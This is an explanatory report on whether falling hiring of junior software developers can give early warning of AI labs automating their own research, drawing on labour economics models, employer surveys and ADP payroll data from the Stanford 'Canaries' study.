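# Entry-level software employment as a leading indicator of automated AI research

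## What the indicator is supposed to track

Entry-level software employment means the jobs that programmers hold at the start of their careers, or the hiring of such programmers. Economists study it to learn how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting work. Some AI forecasters also hope to infer from it how much of the engineering inside AI labs AI systems have taken over. AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop frontier models, the most capable of their time. The forecasters reason that if an AI system can do a junior programmer's work in a lab, it can do that work elsewhere too, and other firms will then hire fewer junior programmers.

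Direct evidence would be better, but little of it has been public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of lab researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. It found that outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to release. Companies often have little incentive to collect the data, may not want rivals to see how they work, and can gain from publishing only what attracts investors. OpenAI has since published figures about itself in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Anthropic has done the same in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Both labs still decide what to measure and when to publish, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its numbers.

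Labour statistics, by contrast, are public and frequent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its *Canaries Dashboard* every month using records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, and includes separate figures for software developers by age. AI labs guard their strategies, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) observe in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, but anyone can read their hiring pages.

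The question matters in late 2026 because both AI's role in coding and entry-level software employment have changed. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. The Stanford series shows a large decline in employment among developers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022.

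Forecasters already use proxies. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes two: the growth of inputs such as computing power, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", which is extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The warning also applies to junior programmers' jobs, because they are very easy to measure.

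### Automated AI research and its layers

Automated AI research is AI systems doing the work of developing better AI, from writing experiment code to choosing which experiments to run. Published definitions are broader. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that accelerates the work, and deliberately do not distinguish AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole teams of artificial researchers. This matters when forecasting from employment, because a tool that makes every engineer 20% faster counts as automated AI research under a broad definition even if no engineer loses a job.

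The work has layers, and AI can take them over at different times:

- Writing code: implementing an experiment, finding and fixing bugs, making programs run more efficiently.
- Running experiments: launching them on many machines, watching for failures, collecting and analysing the results.
- Choosing what to try: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, setting priorities, dividing scarce computing power among projects.

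At most labs, research engineers do most of the coding and run most of the experiments, while research scientists make most of the decisions about which experiments to run. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks by difficulty, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. AI research becomes fully automated only when AI can do the tasks at the top, and Toner and colleagues caution that evidence about those tasks may arrive only shortly before full automation.

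A junior programmer at a bank or a retailer writes code to someone else's specification, tests it and fixes it. This work overlaps heavily with the coding layer, a little with running experiments, and hardly at all with choosing what to try. Even a perfect count of junior jobs would therefore be evidence mainly about the coding layer. The layers can be automated to very different degrees. OpenAI, for example, reports that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The boundaries between layers are blurry, though. Chan and colleagues classify writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, and planning a new software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment.

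Automation is also a matter of degree. Epoch AI splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has adopted this scale for its disclosures. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Level 3 work resembles a junior programmer's job, which suggests that junior hiring could react at that level, well before AI leads any research.

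### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before. The gains compound because each improved AI finds even better ways to build AI, and each round takes less time than the last.

Automated coding does not produce this by itself. Toner and colleagues explain why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about the diminishing returns from speeding up one part of a process. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the time in a research project, and AI makes the coding *k* times faster while everything else stays as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

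1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If coding is half the work of a lab's research and AI does it ten times faster, the research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the research would go only twice as fast.

Chan and colleagues raise the opposite case, in which AI might do nearly everything in a lab while a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, holds up the rest. Automating that last task could then suddenly accelerate research. Most of the decline in junior hiring would already have happened by then, so it would give no warning.

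### Leading, coincident and lagging

A leading indicator is a measurable series that moves before the thing one wants to know about. A coincident indicator moves at the same time, and a lagging indicator moves afterward. In house-building, the number of permits is a leading indicator of construction activity because builders obtain permits before they start work. Hours worked on building sites are a coincident indicator, and the count of finished homes is a lagging indicator that trails activity by months.

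An indicator leads or lags only relative to a particular target. The Stanford researchers describe parts of the labour market as a leading indicator of employment in the wider economy, and make no claim about AI research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change hiring at other companies. Forecasters of AI research reason in the opposite direction, from other companies to the labs. But if the labs change before the rest of the economy, junior hiring elsewhere is a lagging indicator of automated coding in the labs.

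The indicator may still lead takeoff. The forecaster's warning time is the time from automated junior engineering in the labs to takeoff, minus the time from that same starting point to a visible fall in the statistics. To illustrate, if the statistics fall after eighteen months, a takeoff at three years leaves eighteen months' warning, but a takeoff at one year begins six months before the fall. For any given delay in the statistics, a faster takeoff leaves less warning, and a warning would be worth most when takeoff is fast. Toner and colleagues see a similar weakness even in employment data from the labs themselves, because AI that takes over research quickly could sideline people before their employers change whom they hire and fire.

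### Three tests

An indicator of automated AI research has to respond to its target, move early enough to be useful, and not respond much to other things. The canaries that miners once took underground, from which the Stanford dashboard gets its name, met all three conditions. Carbon monoxide affected the birds before it affected the miners, and not much else in a pit would make a canary collapse.

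Junior programming employment may not fall steadily as automation advances. Chan and colleagues expect human labour in labs to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. The number of researchers could then stay high or even rise while AI takes over more tasks. If the same holds for programmers at other firms, junior employment could stay flat or rise during the period that interests forecasters.

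The timing question is whether *G* − *D* is positive and large enough for someone to act on. As for other influences, Chan and colleagues list funding cycles, labour-market conditions and changes in company strategy as reasons why even a lab's own headcount might change without any change in automation. The wider market for programmers is exposed to all of these rival causes, which economists call confounders, and to others.

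### The chain of inference

The proposed inference has four steps. They would occur in the order given, but the forecaster observes only the last and has to work back to the first.

1. AI systems do junior engineering work inside AI labs. A lab can hand its coding to AI and go on hiring juniors, because it is growing or because it finds other work for them. It can also stop hiring juniors for reasons of its own. A forecaster therefore has to check this step against the labs' own hiring, and against direct measures of what AI does there.

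2. The same tools reach other firms that employ programmers. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, a 2025 study of technology firms, openly assumes that AI affects engineering at technology companies first and at other companies later. The length of the delay is uncertain. Lab staff use new models before the public can, know the models' strengths, and adapt them to their own tasks, and a lab that keeps its best model for internal use lengthens the delay further. Task exposure also enters here. It is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does, and a forecaster needs it to judge whether programmers outside the labs do work that the tools can take over.

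3. Those firms hire fewer junior programmers. They might instead use AI to help juniors do more (complementary use) rather than to do the work in their place (automation), or they might build more software with the same staff, or cut pay instead of jobs. They might also hire fewer juniors without any help from AI. Second Thoughts blamed the soft market of that time mainly on interest rates and a correction after the pandemic, and in June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, still put weak entry-level hiring down to a job market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Separating AI from its confounders is mostly a problem about this step.

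4. The fall appears in public statistics. Whether it does depends on which firms the data cover, whom the statisticians count as a programmer and as a beginner, and whether they count jobs or hires.

This chain does not include the step from automated coding in the labs to takeoff, and Amdahl's law applies to that step. Toner and colleagues accept that employment patterns at firms outside the AI industry could provide some evidence about automated AI research, but call them a more indirect signal than what happens inside AI companies. That seems right, since employment in a lab is direct evidence about the first step, and any inference from employment elsewhere has to go through the other three.

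### What counts as entry-level employment

A stock is the number of people in a job at a given moment, and a flow is the number who enter or leave during a period. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus those who entered, minus those who left, so a change in hiring affects the stock gradually.

A firm that hires 24 programmers a year, all aged 22, and keeps each of them past the age of 25 has 96 programmers aged 22 to 25 at any time. If it halves its hiring to 12 a year, the flow of new hires falls by 50% at once. The stock of programmers in that age group falls by only 12.5% after a year, to 84, and takes four years to settle at 48. This is a strong reason for a forecaster who needs early warning to look at hires. Layoffs, however, cut the stock immediately and may leave the number of hires unchanged.

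Stock and flow can even move in opposite directions. On a personal blog, Vivek Haldar points out that openings for junior engineers can increase while the number employed is still down, and he treats openings as the leading series. However, firms advertise some jobs that they never fill, and they can withdraw advertisements within days of bad financial news, so openings may give an earlier signal but be more sensitive to other causes.

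"Entry-level" is also usually measured in one of two ways, by age or by job grade. Payroll data commonly include workers' ages, so the Stanford researchers count those aged 22 to 25 as early-career. Companies' personnel records and job advertisements use grades, such as "junior". A count by grade includes a 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer and leaves out a 24-year-old who has already been promoted, while a count by age does the opposite. Grades also differ from firm to firm, and a firm that gives its new graduates a more senior title lowers the count by grade but not the count by age. The number of workers in an age band can change with the number of people graduating. It also falls if a firm hires as many juniors as before but takes them at 26 instead of 23, which leaves the count by grade unchanged.

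## How automated engineering work would reach junior hiring

AI can take over a large part of programmers' work without reducing the number of programmers. If software takes less labour to write, it becomes cheaper, and customers may buy enough extra software to keep everyone employed. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

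### A simple model

Suppose AI removes a share *s* of the labour that goes into each unit of software. Labour per unit falls to 1 − *s* of its old level. If labour is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 1 − *s* of its old level too. With a constant elasticity *e*, customers then buy (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) times as much software as before. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so relative to its old level it becomes

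(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*).

If AI halves the labour (*s* = 0.5), the results are as follows, with the old level as 1:

| Elasticity *e* | Software sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In this model, the same rate of automation can lead to a 29% loss of jobs, no change, or a 41% gain, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. Inferring automation from employment is just as uncertain. A 20% fall in employment would mean that AI has removed 20% of the labour needed per unit of output if demand does not respond to price, 36% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 67% if it is 0.8. If the elasticity is 1 or more, automation could not have caused the fall.

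The model assumes that wages stay the same, that AI costs nothing, that customers respond at once and that all programmers are alike. Changing the assumptions can turn a predicted rise in employment into a fall. If wages are only half the cost of software, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter, and with an elasticity of 1.5 employment falls to 0.77 times its old level instead of rising to 1.41 times. If firms keep the saving as profit, the price stays the same and half the jobs disappear. The formula also breaks down near full automation, because with an elasticity above 1 it gives ever more jobs as *s* approaches 1, although at *s* = 1 there is no work left for people.

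Some of the technology workers whom Second Thoughts interviewed in 2025 expected demand for software to be elastic. They argued that a shortage of engineers had always held software back, so lower costs would let companies build a backlog of features and internal tools that had been too expensive. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. One experienced engineer expected a less dramatic change, because new programming tools have automated skilled work every ten or twenty years and engineers have moved on to other problems each time. Second Thoughts itself leaned toward predicting a steep decline in engineering jobs.

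Jobs also consist of tasks that depend on one another. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the O-ring model, in which every task has to go well for the result to be acceptable. Automating some tasks in such a job doesn't necessarily make the worker dispensable, and it can make good work on the remaining tasks more valuable. An engineer who no longer writes much code may still be the person who finds out what the customer needs, but a junior who does little except the automated tasks is less protected from replacement.

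Total programming employment can rise while junior employment falls. Suppose juniors and seniors each do half the work at equal pay, and AI removes 80% of the junior labour and 20% of the senior labour in each unit of software. Each unit then needs half as much labour. If its price also halves and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, total employment rises to 1.41 times its old level, with junior employment falling to 0.57 times and senior employment rising to 2.26 times.

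### Why juniors might be hit first

Much of what a beginner knows is already in writing. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) distinguishes codifiable knowledge, the explicit rules and procedures that manuals and databases can convey, from tacit knowledge, the skills and insights that people struggle to put into words and learn by working beside someone who has them. A new graduate knows a programming language and its common libraries, and AI models learn both from the documentation and open-source code in their training data. An engineer with ten years at a firm also knows things learned on the job, such as why nobody should restart the billing system on the last day of the month.

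Second Thoughts' interviewees made a similar distinction. A senior manager at a large technology company said that ten years earlier, writing good database queries on a whiteboard could win a candidate the job, but that it no longer does. AI tools were still poor at overall architecture and at connecting distant parts of a large code base. However, those interviews date from early 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so some of the senior work that looked safe then may no longer be.

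Junior work is also easy to check. An automated test can show within seconds whether a web form rejects invalid dates, while a bad choice of architecture may take two years to become apparent. AI developers can use automated tests to train their models, which is one reason Second Thoughts gives for expecting engineering to be automated early.

Senior engineers already divide projects into pieces, assign them and review the results. They can do the same with AI agents instead of junior engineers. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) use "absorption" to describe entry-level work moving into a workflow between a senior engineer and an AI. They interviewed six experienced engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates about to enter the profession, all from their own networks. These interviews can show how the substitution happens at some firms, but not how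 common it is.

Who gains from AI may depend on how independently it works. Ide describes earlier theoretical work with Eduard Talamàs in which AI that can only assist people mostly benefits the least knowledgeable, while AI that works autonomously mostly benefits the most knowledgeable. A tool that completes a beginner's half-written function makes the beginner more useful, but an agent that writes the whole function lets a senior engineer give it work the beginner would have done. Automated AI research depends on agents, so studies of how coding assistants affected juniors in 2023 may be a poor guide to how agents affect them in 2026.

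Autor and Thompson (2025) reach a related result in *Expertise* by assuming that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the difficult tasks, less expert workers can enter, so pay falls and employment rises. They compared 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found both patterns. Computers took over much of the routine work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, leaving them with harder tasks. The number of these clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks. Their number grew from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14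 to $12.

If AI mainly takes the easy parts of programming, this theory predicts fewer junior programmers and higher pay for those who remain. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for the accounting clerks' case, which is that rising productivity might have satisfied the demand for bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1, so it can't settle whether the elasticity is in fact above 1, which the simple model's prediction depends on.

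### The case for hiring more juniors

AI might instead let people with less training do work that once required an expert. Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI's particular opportunity is to extend the reach and value of human expertise, by combining information and rules with acquired experience to support decisions. Second Thoughts similarly found that the people in technology companies who reported the largest productivity gains were often product managers and others with a little technical knowledge, who could now build small tools without an engineer.

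Some practitioners apply the argument directly to junior programmers. Willison (2026) quotes the conclusions of a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, whose participants thought juniors were more profitable than ever. They argued that AI shortens the initial period in which a new hire costs more than they contribute, and that juniors learn the tools faster because they have fewer old habits. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 2026 impact report* (2026), a benchmark covering more than 400 companies, offers modest support for this view, finding that junior engineers saved 4.9 hours a week with AI, against 4.8 for the most senior. But the difference is tiny, and an hour of a junior's time is worth less to a firm than an hour of a senior's.

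Even if AI makes juniors more productive, they may not be worth hiring. A firm could instead have a senior do the work with AI and hire nobody, and AI may have made the senior more productive too.

### The junior hire as an investment

*The AI Becker problem*, by Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, uses the work of the economist Gary Becker to explain why firms have always had a reason to hesitate before hiring juniors. Training makes a junior more valuable to every employer, so a rival can poach the junior once the firm has paid for it. Firms still train juniors who do enough useful work along the way to cover the cost. When AI does that work almost for free, juniors can no longer cover the cost of their training by doing it.

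*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain over a whole career. AI raises the floor, which is what a junior must be able to do to add value beyond what AI does alone. It can also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. The central result is that careers are certain to stay at least as profitable as before AI if the ratio of the ceiling to the floor exceeds Euler's number, about 2.72. Below that, the training period shrinks, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could make such careers collapse.

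For example, an engineer who produces $300,000 of work a year with AI, where AI alone would produce $100,000, has a ratio of 3. If better models raise both figures by $100,000, the ratio drops to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the engineer produces more. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing this as a race between the floor, here AI's output alone, and the ceiling, the engineer's output with AI. Theory alone cannot show which will grow faster in percentage terms, and the answer could differ between a bank's programmers and a lab's.

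In Ide's model, automation can change where juniors work without changing how many have jobs. Each expert needs a certain number of novices for the tasks that machines cannot do, and every novice finds a place. If each expert needs four novices, and there are as many novices as experts, the best quarter of experts employ them all. If automation reduces the need to two, the best half of experts employ them, so half the novices now work for weaker experts who previously employed none. Ide points to press reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, though these are only anecdotes. If automation has this effect, a national count of junior jobs would miss it, and a forecaster would have to look at where juniors work.

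The value of a junior also depends on how long the firm expects to need one. Suppose a firm loses $60,000 on a junior in the first year and gains $40,000 in every later year. It breaks even after two and a half years. Managers who expect AI to do the job after two years will not hire the junior, even if AI can do none of the work today. Thoughtworks' participants drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, calling juniors a "call option on future productivity", meaning that the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. This reasoning works best for a firm that can let the junior go at low cost. A firm that can hire an experienced engineer later could also wait.

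### How AI can cut hiring without doing the work

AI can cause a fall in junior hiring that isn't evidence of what AI can do, for example when employers act on what they expect it to do later. An engineering manager at a company of about 200 people told Second Thoughts that AI was not making the team more productive, but that senior executives expected it to do entry-level jobs within a year and had changed their hiring priorities accordingly.

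Although a freeze of this kind happens before any automation, it reflects what executives believe about AI. Executives and forecasters read many of the same announcements, so a forecaster who has already taken the announcements into account and then treats the freeze as new evidence counts them twice.

Hiring freezes also exaggerate the fall in a firm's need for juniors. Ide cites research by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes the number of juniors a firm wants for each senior, and hiring stops and then oscillates while the firm adjusts. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and loses a quarter of them each year to promotion or departure, so it normally hires 25. If it decides that it needs only 75 juniors, it can reach that number by hiring nobody for a year, after which it needs about 19 hires a year. Hiring falls by 100% during the freeze, although the firm's need for juniors has fallen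 by only 25%.

AI spending can also crowd out payroll. In April 2026 Meta told its staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that the company had forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year, almost double the previous year's. Katie Paul of Reuters heard Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tell employees that the company's two major costs were computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. Zuckerberg said that getting staff to use AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs". The budget figures make his explanation plausible, though a chief executive facing angry employees has reason to play down the role of AI tools.

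Meta is not alone. LeadDev's *Are Amazon, Microsoft and Meta bankrolling AI with layoffs* puts the large technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion, up 77% on 2025. Scott Herren, then Cisco's finance chief, described job cuts there as "reallocating" money rather than trying to save it, according to Quartz (2026). Crowding out tracks the AI boom, since firms buy more chips when they expect more from AI. But a forecaster can read capital spending directly from company accounts, so junior hiring adds little information about it.

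Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. This makes the reasons employers give for reducing hiring less reliable, though it does not itself reduce hiring. Fortune (2026) reported in February that US employers had attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of all announced cuts, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were presenting the results of past overhiring as good news. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has agreed that some companies engage in AI washing.

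If firms attribute job cuts to AI to please investors, it has not worked well. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis in which fewer than half of the past year's job-cut announcements lifted the share price the next day, and companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq index by almost 10% over the following 30 trading days. This weakens the case that pleasing investors is a general motive, though executives may have expected a better response.

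### What employers report

Surveys of employers give very different impressions depending on who conducts them and who responds. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest sample. It draws on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit participants by telephone to verify their positions, and do not pay them. Executives' earlier forecasts of their own firms' employment had also tracked actual employment. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) covers firms in New York and northern New Jersey, which the bank has surveyed about AI every year since 2024.

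Other surveys cover junior jobs more directly. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 110 heads of human resources in late 2025. VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (2026) covers an Oliver Wyman Forum and New York Stock Exchange survey of 415 chief executives. CHRO Association's *New data shows a more hopeful outlook for entry level hires* describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, about half of them in human resources. HR Reporter's *Trouble looms as nearly half of employers will soon stop hiring* covers a February 2026 Resume.org poll of 933 American business leaders. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 591 engineering leaders, is the only one specifically about software developers.

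| Survey | What has already happened | What respondents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | More than 90% report no effect of AI on their firm's employment over three years | Employment 0.7% lower over the next three years because of AI |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | Of service firms using AI, about 15% hired fewer people because of it, 13% hired more and 4% laid people off | |
| Gartner | 22% say at least one business leader in their organisation has stopped entry-level hiring because of AI | |
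| Oliver Wyman Forum, in VCPost | | 43% expect to reduce their focus on entry-level hiring, up from 17% a year earlier |
| Strada Institute, in CHRO Association | | Those who expect AI to add entry-level jobs in 2026 outnumber those who expect cuts by nearly 2.7 to 1 |
| Resume.org, in HR Reporter | 21% have frozen entry-level hiring | Nearly half expect to stop it within two years |
| LeadDev | | 62% expect fewer junior developers to be hired |

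The central-bank surveys find small effects so far, but they cover all occupations, and an average over cooks, accountants and programmers could hide a large change among junior programmers. In a Goldman Sachs survey of its own bankers, reported by Fortune (2025), the bankers said that 11% of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31% of those in technology, media and communications.

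Executives who expect cuts expect to make them mostly by hiring less, which is one more reason to watch hires. Yotzov and colleagues asked a subsample of British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how they would do it, and the firms attributed about two-thirds of the expected reduction to hiring fewer people. Respondents to the New York Fed's survey also report reduced hiring more often than layoffs.

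Firms' predictions about how AI will affect their staffing should be treated with caution. Many of the New York firms that expected in 2024 to lay people off because of AI had not done so a year later. Predictions about hiring look somewhat more accurate. In 2025, nearly a quarter of the service firms that planned to use AI told the New York Fed that they expected to hire fewer people as a result, and in 2026 about 15% of service firms using AI reported that they had hired fewer people because of it. This comparison is rough because the two groups of firms are not the same.

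LeadDev's 62% measures opinion about what will happen to junior developers, and respondents can hold that opinion without planning to hire fewer. In LeadDev's 2025 report, cited in Murphy's *Do junior devs still have a path to senior roles*, 54% thought AI would reduce junior hiring over the longer term, but only 18% expected fewer junior hires within a year. The Oliver Wyman and Strada results nearly contradict each other, although both surveys asked senior executives about the near future. A firm can reduce its "focus" on juniors while AI creates some new junior posts, but differences in wording and sampling are a likelier explanation. The Resume.org poll deserves the least weight. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at executives can attract impostors, who in one study made up as many as 80% of respondents, so a poll of business leaders is weak evidence unless the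 pollster shows how it found and checked them.

### How an AI lab differs from an ordinary firm

The same coding agent could have opposite effects on hiring at a retailer and at an AI lab. A retailer whose systems need about the same amount of work each year can use the agent to employ fewer programmers. A lab is usually growing fast. If its research workload quadruples in a year and AI halves the labour each unit of work takes, it needs twice as many people.

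A lab competing to build the best model also has almost no limit to the research it would like to do, whereas a retailer eventually has a good enough website. In the simple model, the lab's demand for engineering is highly elastic, so it does more engineering when engineering gets cheaper. Second Thoughts observes that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development gives labs an unusually strong motive to automate their work. A lab can therefore automate heavily and hire heavily at the same time.

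Computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. Once agents make code easier to produce, a lab may have more experiments ready than its chips can handle, and another junior engineer then adds little. Agents run on chips too, so a junior engineer's salary competes with spending on computing both for experiments and for the agents that help prepare them. Meta's cuts show how a company that builds its own models can face this choice between staff and computing while it is still far from automating its research.

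Labs also select for rare ability. In a 2025 lecture, Garicano argued that AI lets one person's good judgement spread instantly at low cost, which favours a single great expert over ten mediocre ones. A lab that hires on this principle may take few juniors, and may want a brilliant 23-year-old more for ideas than for routine code. Its junior hiring would then be weak evidence of whether AI can do an ordinary junior programmer's work.

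The labs may therefore be the first employers to automate junior engineering and the last to reduce junior hiring. A bank or retailer with steady software needs and a fixed budget could hire fewer juniors soon after it gets the tools, while the lab that built them is still recruiting. Weak junior hiring elsewhere might then be a sign of automation even when the labs' headcounts are rising, and a hiring freeze at a lab might only reflect a decision to spend more on chips.

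## Choosing a count of entry-level software jobs

No public data series tracks junior programming jobs monthly across the United States with a large enough sample to be reliable. Government surveys cover the whole country but sample few young programmers. Payroll and résumé records include many more, but only those whose employers use a particular payroll company or who keep a profile online. Data on job advertisements are available soonest, but they measure hiring plans rather than employment.

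| Series | What it counts | Delay | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People in work, by age and occupation | A few weeks | About 60,000 households a month |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | People in work, by age and occupation | Annual; 2024 was the latest year available in August 2026 | Far larger than the CPS |
| ADP payroll records | Full-time jobs, by age and occupation | About two months | 3.5 to 5 million workers a month |
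| Government administrative records | Jobs and hires, by age, industry and state | Several months | Nearly all employers |
| Résumé data | Jobs that people list on professional profiles | Depends on when people update their profiles | People with online profiles |
| Indeed postings | Job advertisements, by occupation and title | Days to weeks | One large jobs site |
| Lightcast postings | Job advertisements, with their full text | Often a year or more in published studies | Nearly all US online vacancies |

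### The two household surveys

The US government calculates the unemployment rate from the CPS, which works well for large groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale used the CPS and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

The CPS is close to useless for tracking junior programmers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, count only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in each month's sample. If the expected number is 36, chance alone typically moves the count by about √36 = 6 people, or 17%. The change between two independent samples would typically be about 24%. Halving the hiring of juniors would reduce their number by only about 12.5% in a year, so a forecaster could easily miss it. Averaging several months reduces the noise less than averaging independent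 samples would, because interviewers return to the same households.

The ACS has a much larger sample, but it comes out only once a year. A fall in junior employment that began in early 2025 would not have shown up in any ACS data available in August 2026. The 2024 totals are also harder to compare with earlier years, because the Census Bureau revised the population estimates it uses to weight the responses, mainly because it had improved its method for estimating immigration. It advises users to compare percentages and averages across years where possible, rather than totals such as the number of young developers.

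### ADP payroll records

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and include only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. An earlier edition, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample each month. The CPS sample includes no more than about 51,000 employed people of all ages.

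ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to government occupation codes, which lets the researchers track software developers separately. But about 30% of workers have no recorded title. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded.

The size of the measured fall depends on how missing occupations are filled in. In June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations was 12% below its November 2022 level by the researchers' main method. The fall was 7% when they filled gaps using only earlier records, and 8% when they filled none. The results may differ because a later record can supply a missing occupation for 2022, but no later record exists yet for June 2026. New hires have no earlier record either, so some of the most recent ones may be missing from the count. All three methods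 show a fall, but the possible undercount is a reason for caution about the last few months of the series.

The sample is also unrepresentative. Manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms are over-represented, very few firms have under ten employees, and AI-exposed occupations make up more of the workforce than in the national surveys. Keeping only firms that stay in the data throughout favours those that do well. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls.

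This bias cancels out of a comparison of two groups' growth if survival inflates both by the same factor. It does not cancel if young programmers have moved to firms outside the sample, such as start-ups founded since 2021, because the payroll data would then show a loss of junior jobs that had not happened nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, though ADP has few very small firms. They also cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, and more senior ones, which makes a large move of juniors into such firms less likely.

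### What the Stanford study found

The researchers rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and divide them into five groups, with software developers in the most exposed group. They then compare employment across groups and ages since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They find no economy-wide displacement. By June 2026, employment had risen by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But total employment fell by about 2% among workers aged 22 to 25, while it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

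The fall among the young was confined to exposed occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed workers kept pace with the less exposed, their employment would have reached 1.10 times its starting level. It actually reached 0.89, and

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

which is a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

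The 11% fall and the 19% shortfall describe the same people, and the 8-point difference comes from growth in the comparison group, which includes health aides, nurses and stock clerks. If employers had hired no additional young people for those jobs, the shortfall would have been 11%, with the same number of exposed workers employed. The 19% therefore depends partly on demand for work that has little to do with AI.

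The published headline figures also can't be read as a trend, because they use two different measures. The 13% decline in the first edition (August 2025) and the 16% in the November 2025 edition come from regressions that adjust for changes at each firm, while the 19% in the August 2026 edition is the simple ratio above. By that ratio, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points over the next eleven months, not by the 6 points between the 13% and 19% figures.

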